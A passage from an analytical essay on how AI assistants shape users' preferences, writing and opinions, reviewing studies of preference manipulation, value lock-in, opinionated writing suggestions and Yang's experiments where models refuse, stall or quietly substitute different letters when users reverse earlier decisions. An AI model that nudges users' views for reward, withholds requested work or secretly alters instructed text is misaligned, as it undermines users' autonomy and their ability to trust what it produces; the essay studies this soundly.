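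Updating the profile regularly doesn't solve this. Once an assistant has changed what someone wants, the person may sincerely ask for more of the same at every update. If Ruth has come to like generic drafts, a new profile will record that correctly, and initial reward will then protect the new taste.

Even a better formula cannot settle every case from the ratings alone. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if the assistant made him a believer. They also imagine Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to urge her to exercise, but would welcome the urging once she felt energized. The ratings are the same in both cases, yet most people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. Any rule based only on the ratings must treat the two cases alike, so the assistant also needs to know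 what kind of change is involved and how it would come about.

The examples show that each objective can go wrong, either by rewarding bad influence or by forbidding too much. In the five cases for which the paper works out the best policies, the best policy is inaction every time under constrained real-time reward and in four cases under ParetoUD. But Carroll and colleagues picked these cases to expose problems, so we can't use the count to estimate how often a real assistant would face them. That depends on how easily people's preferences change and how much reward the change brings, both of which have to be measured.

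### Paul and Pettigrew on changing selves

Philosophers have asked similar questions about people who choose for themselves. L. A. Paul studies transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people what having it is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also changes their core preferences. Someone without children therefore can't work out how much they would value being a parent, so they can't compare the expected values of their options in the ordinary way.

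According to Bykvist's (2015) review, also titled *Transformative Experience*, Paul's answer is that such a choice can be rational if the person values finding out what the experience is like, whether it turns out well or badly. This suggests that an assistant should leave the choice to the user. Ruth might reasonably decide to try another style for a month out of curiosity, but her curiosity wouldn't justify nudging her without her knowledge.

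Several philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Harman's argument that looking after a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. Paul replies that someone with enough of this experience has already been transformed. Kind thinks the difference is one of degree, and that a person with a good imagination can work up from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Moss defends Paul's conclusion with a different argument. If half of all parents report a certain feeling, a person can't conclude that their own chance is 50 percent unless they know they don't belong to a group with a different rate. An assistant that forecast Ruth's future tastes from those of other users would have the same problem.

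Paul's argument applies only weakly to Ruth's drafts, because a new e-mail style is hardly comparable to having a child. It applies better to an assistant that advises people on their careers, beliefs or relationships. Small steps can also add up to a transformation, as in the entry's account of love, where decades together transform people even though no single coffee or dinner does.

Pettigrew (2018) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that people can choose rationally by taking a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. In one example, Aneri is choosing between conservation work and the police. Conservation suits her present values. Police work would frustrate her now, but it would probably lead her to value conformity more, and would then suit her very slightly better than conservation does today. In a shorter piece, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*,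 he describes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than as one unified person.

In a simple version of Ruth's case, only two selves count, and each scores all ten days. The original Ruth values the terse style at 50 and the generic one at 20, and the changed Ruth values them at 30 and 80. The terse style has the higher weighted score if the original Ruth gets more than 62.5 percent of the weight. The method makes the disagreement precise, but somebody still has to set the weights. Pettigrew devotes the second part of the book to how to set them. A company that set them for its users could choose the weights that suited its product.

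It is also unclear whether a self that exists only because of the nudge should count. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who could become pregnant now, while she has a virus that would very probably give her child cancer at around forty, or wait three months and avoid the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that child and prefer them to any other she might have had. Her later preference seems a poor reason not to wait, but final reward relies on this kind of later approval.

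Ratings by different selves are also hard to compare. The 74 points in the ten-day example come from two versions of Ruth, and the second may give high ratings more freely. If each of her points is worth less than two thirds of one of the original Ruth's, the nudge no longer wins. Pettigrew discusses one method of comparison, the zero–one rule, which gives each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Under that rule, the terse style earns 10 points over ten days and the nudge earns 9, so the ranking reverses even though each self's preferences are the same as before.

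Asking people to exaggerate their ratings doesn't help. Carroll and colleagues note that the original Bob could exaggerate his dislike of conspiracy theories until influencing him was no longer worthwhile, but the changed Bob could then exaggerate in the other direction, and so on without end.

### Assistants anchored to past values

An assistant can also influence people by slowing down changes that they would otherwise make. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with three positions in a space of values: the user's values V, the assistant's picture of them M, and the values that would serve the user best in present conditions, E. Leaving out other people's influence and random exploration, each step changes the user and the assistant as follows:

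new V = V + a(M − V) + w(E − V)

new M = M + λ(V − M)

*a* is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them, *w* is how quickly the user adapts to conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant learns. The second line is the exponential smoothing described earlier, with λ as the fixed fraction. The paper's name for *a* is "alignment strength", although pulling the user strongly towards an old picture of them is nearly the opposite of doing what they want now.

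If conditions change at a constant speed, the user ends up behind them by

(1 + a/λ) / w steps

The default settings are a = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. Changing the first two gives these delays:

| Assistant's pull (a) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | User's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

At the default settings, the assistant doubles the user's delay. For any positive values in the formula, a stronger pull increases this delay and faster learning reduces it. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the user's total loss rises with a.

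The model's assumptions nearly guarantee the direction of that result. The pull is always towards the past and has no benefits, since the assistant carries out delegated tasks equally well without it. The model also defines E as the right destination. If society were moving towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, an assistant that held people back might benefit them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish harmful change from beneficial change.

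The constant gap between the user and the assistant's picture of the user depends on λ but not on a. When conditions change at the default rate of 0.002 units per step, the gap is only 0.02 units, and by the paper's formula for usage, people would use the assistant 99.8 percent of the time. Users stop only when the assistant seems out of date to them. If both have fallen behind the changing conditions together, the assistant still seems to know the user well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

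They also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants with social influence. After a sudden change in conditions, users took longer to recover when this influence was stronger, most clearly when a was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme change, users with a = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a = 0.5 were still far from recovering when the run ended 120 steps later.

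Despite that delay, the user in the equations eventually catches up if conditions stop changing. With the default settings and no social influence, the remaining gap halves about every 14 steps without any pull, every 32 steps at a = 0.1, and every 89 steps at a = 0.5. A step doesn't correspond to any period of real time, so it is unknown whether catching up would take weeks or decades.

The paper's remedies are to weaken the pull and speed up the assistant's learning when the user has fallen behind. A real assistant couldn't do this directly, because it doesn't know which values would serve the user best. Faster learning would also make it overreact to noise. The model leaves out this problem because its assistant observes the user's values without error.

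Tomašev and colleagues connect their result to Pettigrew's view. An assistant that learns only from the past gives all the weight to the user's past selves and none to future ones. Gârbacea expects limits on personalization to keep such lock-in manageable, but setting them would require a rough estimate of *a* for real people, which would have to come from experiments.

### One model and many users

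The remaining model concerns feedback between a language model and a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" to mean a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives die out. This is broader than an assistant holding one person to an old profile, but the same kind of feedback could affect both.

In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although their own earlier beliefs went into it, so they count the same evidence again in every round.

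Let c be the trust that the AI places in each person's belief and h the trust that each person places in the AI's, where 1 means as much as in their own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth in the long run if

(N − 1) · c · h > 1

With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.1, the product is exactly 1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). The AI takes on a tenth of each person's confidence, which adds up to ten people's worth, and each person takes back a tenth of that total. Each person therefore gets back as much confidence as they already had and mistakes it for new evidence. With any more trust, the false confidence grows faster than the real evidence.

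For an assistant that learns from only one user, N − 1 is 1, so c times h has to be greater than 1. If the assistant trusts Ruth's statements exactly as much as its own estimate, she would have to trust its estimate of her preferences more than her own. That is possible, but it is a much stronger condition than the one for a model that learns from millions of people. The theorem also applies only loosely here, because it is about a fact that stays the same, whereas Ruth's preferences can change and she can't measure them as she could a temperature.

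The threshold follows from the mathematics, but the values of c and h for real people and chatbots are unknown. A large population doesn't automatically satisfy the condition, since people may trust each opinion in a summary of five million less than they trust the view of each of five friends.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted another copy, which was presented as an expert but had read only their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions became less diverse and ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result held across eight runs. However, the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no outside evidence, so some convergence was expected. The move to extremes is more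 surprising, but it may be specific to the language model and not occur in people.

For evidence from real use, they analysed 12 months of WildChat conversations that about 167,000 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart the users' concepts were in the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

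If chatting with an AI makes people's ideas more alike, the diversity of those ideas should fall over time. Diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also predicted that the trend would turn downward whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model, because that version had learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, it did after all three switches they could test, but results varied on other measures. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for who was writing, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

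When a company replaces a model, the new version has newer training data, but it may also be better at some tasks, which would change what people ask it to do. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity fell. Someone who asks a chatbot about fewer political topics hasn't necessarily changed their mind about any of them, and the conversations don't show what the same people would have written without the chatbot.

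## Writing experiments: does assistance change how people write and what they think?

Chat logs don't show what people would have written without an assistant, but experiments can estimate this by randomly giving an assistant to some people and not others. People with an assistant may produce different text while using it, come to hold different views, or later write differently without help. Only the last two are changes in the person. For example, Ruth may send a long assisted draft that she would never have written alone, even if her views and the way she writes on her own haven't changed.

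### What happens to the text

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 participants, chosen at random, a chat window with GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. About half of the 55 had the model write at least 40 percent of the essay, by their own estimate. The rest used it mainly for advice or information, and 12 refused to let it write anything.

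The heavy users' essays resembled one another. On a map that places texts with similar meanings close together, they formed a tight cluster in an area with none of the control group's essays. The light users' essays were as spread out as the control group's. Compared with the control group's essays, the heavy users' had half as many pronouns and were 68.9 percent more likely to take no side. That is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the control essays were neutral, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would be.

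This comparison may be biased despite random assignment, because people chose how much to use the model. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more likely to let the model write the essay and also more likely to write a neutral one. Comparing all 55 with the 45 controls would avoid the problem. If the light users were no more neutral than the controls, the increase across all 55 would be about a third. The essays also can't show that anyone's opinion changed. The questionnaire covered how well the essay reflected the writer's views, but not what those views were.

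Heavy users rated their essays about 1.4 standard deviations less "in my voice" than the control group did, and somewhat less creative, but they weren't significantly less satisfied. The groups may still have differed in satisfaction, because with groups this small the study would often miss a difference of less than about 0.7 standard deviations. Even so, the loss of voice was much larger than any loss of satisfaction. Ruth could notice that a draft doesn't sound like her and still be glad to send it.

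Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether people lose less of their voice if they write first and ask only for edits. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's comments on each and the student's own revision. Three models then revised the same first drafts. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and all moved the essays in a similar direction. When asked for general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent. Some of the models' edits also changed an essay's conclusion.

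The paper reports large changes even for "minimal" edits, but the instruction for these was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length but not the extent of the changes. The models changed much less when told to revise for grammar without the expert's comments. On one measure of meaning, two of the models moved the drafts by 0.04 and 0.05 with the grammar instruction, and by 0.35 and 0.24 with the "minimal" one. Adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the effect of grammar edits on another measure, but those comments also included requests to change claims and evidence. Ruth therefore risks less by asking for corrections than for a rewrite.

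### Convergence on one style

If everyone's text moves towards the model's habits, people whose habits differ most from the model's could lose the most of their own style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an e-mail asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

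The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A program trained to predict the writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the e-mails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, hardly better than the 55 percent it would get by always predicting "Indian". The e-mails are the best evidence about style because they don't mention foods or festivals that reveal the writer's country.

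In the other texts, the content changed too. Indians writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians without suggestions chose sushi, but three of the 36 with suggestions did. These numbers are too small to show that suggestions change which foods people name, let alone which foods they like.

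Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's assisted essays with the other's unaided essays to see which group moved towards the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Indians may have moved further partly because they took more of their text from the suggestions (53 percent, compared with 42 percent for Americans). The main significance test makes the convergence look more certain than it is, because it treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations even though only 118 people wrote them.

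Convergence also appears in fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some participants story ideas from a language model. Those participants wrote stories that were individually more creative but more similar to one another. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Doshi, Hauser and a colleague later reviewed this experiment alongside studies of other creative tasks and again found better individual work but less variety.

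The task itself can lead people to write texts similar to an AI's, so similarity alone doesn't prove influence. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) therefore compared all 47 participants' answers about a short story with the same AI answers, whether or not the participants had seen them. Those who had seen a complete answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. So a draft could influence Ruth's e-mail even if she deletes the draft and starts again, and her final text would then be weaker evidence of her own style than it looks.

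### Opinionated suggestions and the writer's views

Research on whether writing suggestions can change opinions largely began with Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that included the same question.

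People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people whose assistant opposed it were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, the opinions in their posts moved by 0.5 standard deviations. The effect was largest among the fastest writers, which suggests that some people accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, but those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.34 standard deviations.

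The survey answers changed less than half as much as the text, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. In the control group, 35 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant. Part of the gap between the change in text and the change in stated views may be due to noise in a single survey answer. Even so, an assistant that inferred Ruth's opinions from posts it had helped her write would probably overestimate how much she had changed her mind.

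Participants took the survey in the same sitting as the writing task, so some may have answered simply to be consistent with what they had just written. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it. The researchers doubt that participants were trying to please them, since only about 14 percent guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

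How the influence works is less certain. New arguments probably aren't the whole explanation, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence instead of moving there gradually. Another possibility is that people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has written that social media brings people together may conclude that they believe it.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that the assistants swayed people again when the team repeated the experiment on a second topic. A larger follow-up appeared in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, it involved more than 2,500 people in two experiments on divisive questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost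 half a point closer to the AI's position than people who didn't. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the effect would be about 0.3 standard deviations, somewhat larger than in 2023.

The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions, even though they probably disagreed with the AI more than average to begin with. This suggests that reading a suggestion can be enough to influence someone, so a record of accepted text would understate an assistant's influence.

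Few people notice when an assistant's suggestions are slanted. In the 2023 experiment, only 10 percent of participants whose assistant's suggestions matched their views disagreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those whose assistant's suggestions opposed their views. In the follow-up, about three quarters of people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

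Warnings have not helped much so far. Science News reports that people in the follow-up were strikingly susceptible to the AI's suggestions even with a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. That disclaimer is weak because it doesn't say that the suggestions are biased or in which direction. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) finds the same pattern when people discuss a personal problem with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Naaman, one of the researchers on the writing experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

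Ordinary assistants don't usually have hidden instructions to argue one side, but a memory of Ruth's past opinions could have a similar effect. If that memory included a strong view about driver agencies from her first month in the job, the suggestions might keep leaning towards it. Since people are less likely to notice a slant they agree with, she might not realize that the assistant was making it easier to repeat her old opinion than to form a new one. This would be lock-in, but the experiments didn't test it, because the researchers fixed every assistant's position.

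### Suggestions in the writer's own style

Personalization might remedy the loss of voice. *Who Owns the Text* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested this with 176 people. Each wrote an e-mail without help, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. A randomly chosen half first submitted a writing sample. GPT-4o described each sample's style in five characteristics, such as tone and formality, and the assistant used this description when making suggestions.

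After each task, people rated on a seven-point scale how far they felt the text was theirs. The table also gives the effects on effort, rated quality and the share of the text that came from suggestions:

| Outcome | Ordinary suggestions, compared with no help | Coach, compared with no help | Style-matched suggestions, compared with unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of ownership | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
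| Share of text from suggestions | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |
| Effort | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Quality | −0.28 | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Matching the style restored almost half of the lost sense of ownership, while people accepted slightly more of the AI's text. The results in the first two columns are less certain than those in the third, because the unaided task was always an e-mail. A cover letter full of conventional phrases may feel less personal than an e-mail even when someone writes it alone.

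The finding about matching has a different problem. Only people in the matched group submitted a writing sample, and contributing something of their own may have made the finished text feel more like theirs, regardless of how the assistant used the sample. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people write longer prompts reduced the loss of ownership. A better control group would also submit samples but receive suggestions based on someone else's style.

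There is still a good case that matching suggestions to a person's writing style protects their voice. Unmatched suggestions for cover letters often used stock phrases about leveraging expertise and sharing the company's vision, while matched ones were closer to the writer's level of formality and sentence rhythm. If many people used matched suggestions, their texts should converge less than with unmatched ones.

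But people can feel that a text is their own without having decided what it says, because a model can match their style and still supply the arguments. People took more text from the matched suggestions although judges didn't rate the results as better, so familiarity alone may make suggestions easier to accept. If people also infer their opinions from what they write, a biased argument in Ruth's own style might persuade her more than the same argument in corporate prose. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure people's views, and the experiments on biased suggestions didn't match the suggestions to anyone's style. Comparing matched and unmatched suggestions that argue for the same position would show whether matching hides influence.

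The age and origin of the writing sample also matter. In one case, the assistant learned from a graduate-school personal statement and wrote formal, aspirational sentences for a cover letter, which worked well enough because the two kinds of text are similar. If the sample were e-mails Ruth wrote at the insurer, the suggestions would feel familiar to her but suit her old job.

### When the assistant is gone

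To find an after-effect, researchers have to take the assistant away and test people again, preferably after days or weeks. Of the writing experiments described here, only *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this. It randomly divided 61 students into two groups, and both did creative tasks alone on the first day. For the next five days, one group used ChatGPT and the other continued without it. Everyone worked alone again on day 7 and in a follow-up on day 30.

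Students listed unusual uses for everyday objects and proposed new features for products. Judges rated the ideas students produced with ChatGPT as more novel and more useful. Liu and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared once the students lost access. One of the paper's tables still shows former ChatGPT users ahead on novelty on day 30 (p = 0.038), but either way there is no sign that they had become less creative than the control group.

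Their ideas did remain slightly more alike. These are the average similarities between ideas in the task with everyday objects, where higher values mean less variety:

| When | ChatGPT group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, before ChatGPT | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Days 2 to 6, with ChatGPT | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Day 7, without it | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Day 30, without it | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

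(Differences come from unrounded values.)

About a quarter of the effect remained on day 7 and nearly half on day 30. This doubling is odd because it came in the three weeks after the students stopped using ChatGPT for the experiment. Some may have kept using it on their own, or the object on day 30, a sponge, may have suited one group's habits by chance. Liu and colleagues report a very small p-value for day 30, but each student's ideas appear in many comparisons, so the data contain much less independent evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. The result justifies looking for after-effects but doesn't establish one. It also concerns which ideas people have, and a list of uses for a sponge is little evidence of their prose style or opinions.

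An experiment that didn't involve writing makes lasting influence more plausible. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They kept making the same kind of errors when they did the task without the AI. But learning a wrong rule for sorting images is different from picking up a habit of greeting people formally, and people may adopt a rule more readily if they think the AI is an expert.

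It is also unclear whether long use of assistants weakens people's own ability to come up with ideas. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) still presents this as a hypothesis and proposes ways to test it. Archives can't settle the question either. Chatbot vocabulary has spread through public texts, and the German fan writers showed no chatbot-era shift, but neither finding shows how the same people write without help.

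In 2023, Waldron said the team was still investigating how long the effect on opinions lasts, and the 2026 follow-up also collected its ratings after the writing task. Measuring how long the effect lasts is difficult partly because it takes many people. A study needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If half the effect had faded after a month, detecting what remained would take about 1,570 per group, all of whom would have to come back.

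Style may be easier to study, since each person can provide many texts. Researchers could collect unaided e-mails from each participant, then randomly assign them to spend a month with no assistant, an ordinary one or a style-matched one. They would collect unaided e-mails again one day and one month after that period ends. Comparing function words and e-mail length would show whether people's writing had moved towards the assistant's. Asking participants to choose between drafts each time would show whether their taste had moved too.

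## Experiments on memory: does an assistant hold users to their earlier choices?

Suppose Ruth spends an afternoon with her assistant working out why the haulage firm should keep using a driver agency. A week later she asks it for a letter ending the contract. She has just stated the change, so the assistant can't have missed it, whereas models in the simulated tests often missed such changes. But it also has a record of her reasons for keeping the agency, and because of them it may argue with her, hold back the letter, or write a different one.

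Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override a current instruction without the user's authorization. This is narrower than lock-in in general, which also covers an assistant that keeps serving old tastes.

### Complaints from users

Yang first searched Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and kept 118 reports from 2020 to 2026. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt as a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day, pointed out that they had announced several final attempts before, called this procrastination and refused. In another, an assistant refused a technical request because the user had earlier mentioned sleeping badly.

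An engineering student reported that an assistant refused, on safety grounds, to help choose components for an aerospace project, but gave detailed help once the student had signed out. The stored profile may have caused the refusal. However, a model's answers also vary between attempts, and a single comparison can't show which was the cause.

The reports show that people run into this behaviour, but not how often, because Yang searched for complaints of this kind and few people post about an assistant that did its job. Some reports also come from companion apps, which may resist deletion because the company wants to keep its customers.

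### Six models and a reversed decision

To test whether the history itself causes the resistance, Yang had six models each hold ten-round conversations with a program playing an executive. In the scenario, the executive had removed a senior technical employee called Alex four months earlier. In one version the executive stayed sure this was right, in another had doubts but kept returning to that view, and in a third came to see the removal as a mistake.

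The executive then reversed course without giving a reason. After the first two versions, the request was for an e-mail offering Alex the job back. After the third, it was for an announcement that the company would look for someone else. The table also includes a second scenario, about a company going public:

| Model | Alex: wrote the requested text | Alex: texts with unrequested changes | Second scenario: carried out the decision / changed it / withheld the text |
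|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 in the second scenario) | 45 of 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |
| All | 197 of 270 | 71 | 9 / 36 / 45 |

The models fulfilled 197 of the 270 requests about Alex. When the same requests came without any conversation before them, five of the models fulfilled all 130; the sixth, Gemini, was no longer available for this test. The conversation clearly made a difference, though mostly for some models. Claude accounts for 41 of the 73 failures, and the other five models together fulfilled 86 percent of their requests.

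Claude resisted reversals in both directions. Kimi wrote the announcement in 14 of 15 cases but the e-mail to Alex in only 12 of 30, and GLM showed the same pattern more weakly. Kimi's and GLM's responses seem to reflect a bias about rehiring Alex as well as a tendency to stick to the history.

It is less clear which part of the history mattered. The conversation gave each model both a picture of the executive and facts about the case, and a stranger who had read only those facts might also ask why the plan had changed. In 49 of the 73 failures, the model questioned or postponed the decision instead of refusing outright, and 44 of those responses cited the executive's earlier statements or commitments. That fits Yang's explanation, but a conversation about one decision contains little else for a model to cite. Giving the models the same facts in a third party's report would be a better control.

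Similar caution applies to the 71 texts with unrequested changes. Most changes softened the message but left the decision intact. DeepSeek made 29 of them, nearly all by adding apologies, self-blame or conciliatory phrases to the e-mail to Alex. The audit covered only the 197 texts that followed a conversation, so it doesn't measure how often DeepSeek would apologize in such an e-mail without one.

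In the second scenario, a founder and the model spent ten turns discussing the founder's concerns about taking a company public. The founder then decided that the company should stay private and asked for an e-mail telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out this decision cleanly, while 45 withheld the e-mail and 36 wrote one announcing a pause, a delay or a plan to resume later.

That result is far worse than the first, and GPT did badly here even though it complied every time in the scenario about Alex. One possible reason is that the decision looked less settled because the founder reached it during the conversation. Yang used a single history for this scenario and reports no baseline without it, so the 10 percent is hard to generalize. In both scenarios, the history was one long conversation in the model's input. These tests didn't cover memories stored between conversations,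 though the same may happen with them.

### Which letter people send

Yang's third study was a preregistered experiment with 360 Americans. They managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup, chose their three best reasons for supporting it, and sent potential investors a letter they had written with an assistant. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

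The assistant responded in one of six ways, which Yang had scripted and assigned at random:

| What the assistant did | Sent the cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing | Wanted suspension at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% | 43% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the person's main reason for investing | 47% | 0% | 53% | 65% |
| Reopened the decision without citing anything specific | 55% | 0% | 45% | 57% |
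| Asked whether the person wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% | 57% |
| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment, without pointing this out | 12% | 75% | 13% | 70% |

When the assistant wrote a suspension letter instead of the cancellation they had asked for, people sent a letter about as often as with the compliant assistant, but three quarters of them sent a suspension. They could read the whole letter before sending it. If they objected that it should announce an exit, the assistant corrected it, but if they asked for different wording, it wrote a more polished suspension. They felt no more pressure than people whose assistant had complied. They rated the assistant 2.6 out of 7 for questioning their decision, compared with 2.5 for the compliant assistant.

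Eleven of the 45 people who sent the suspension later said they wanted to cancel. Yang treats this as a visible gap between what people did and what they intended, but the gap was at least as large among the compliant assistant's 60 users. Of these, 26 ended up wanting a suspension and only seven had sent nothing, so at least 19 sent a cancellation and then said they preferred a suspension. With the substituted letter, at most 18 people sent a letter that didn't match their final answer.

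The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a substituted letter leads people to act differently from what they asked for, but weak evidence that they end up with something they don't want. This is because the story led everyone to the same decision about imaginary money, and many probably weren't very committed to it.

When the assistant resisted openly or asked permission to comment, fewer people sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a cancellation. Citing the person's own earlier reason made no detectable difference compared with reopening the decision without citing anything specific. The sending rate was 8 points lower, with a confidence interval from 25 points lower to 9 points higher. Having to ask again may matter more than being reminded of an earlier reason. In all four of these conditions, the first reply contained no letter, so some people may have stopped because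 of the extra step.

Yang excluded another 125 people who took part on 20 and 21 July, when the platform had a capacity problem and completion times were unusually short. The decision rule was recorded before recruitment resumed and didn't depend on the results. Including these people would hardly change the main finding, since the share of those with the substituted letter who sent the suspension would be 76 percent.

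The larger limits are the script and the single scenario. The assistant's lines were fixed, so the differences between the groups come from its behaviour, but the experiment didn't measure how often real assistants behave in these ways. People might also read a letter about their own savings more carefully.

### Where advice ends and overriding begins

There are reasons for an assistant not to comply at once. A colleague who remembered why Ruth wanted to keep the agency would probably mention it before she ended the contract. A sudden reversal can be a mistake or a reaction to a bad afternoon, and she may have forgotten something in the record, such as a notice period. Even with the compliant assistant, 43 percent of Yang's participants ended up wanting a suspension, so a question might have helped some of them.

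Users can also ask an assistant to hold them to a rule, as Alice did with junk food in Carroll and colleagues' example. In one of the reports Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn a system's architecture told the assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

Psychiatry has a more developed version of this arrangement. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, someone with a severe episodic illness tells clinicians in advance to treat them during a future crisis even if they refuse. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, explain that this can seem the most rational choice to a person who knows how much damage mania will do. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*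 describes a document that the person and the treatment team both sign, and that the person can't revoke in the circumstances they wrote it for.

Even with these formalities, the directives are controversial. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports that the main concern is how to be sure a person's capacity to decide is impaired when clinicians act on the directive. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that people are most likely still legally competent when others enforce such contracts against them.

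An assistant has much less reason to bind anyone, and no good way to judge whether Ruth is fit to decide. But the comparison helps to separate a rule from a habit. "If I'm angry with an agency, make me wait an hour before I write" authorizes the assistant to delay her because it specifies what to do and when, which six months of praising the agency does not. For everyday matters, Ruth should be able to cancel the rule whenever she likes.

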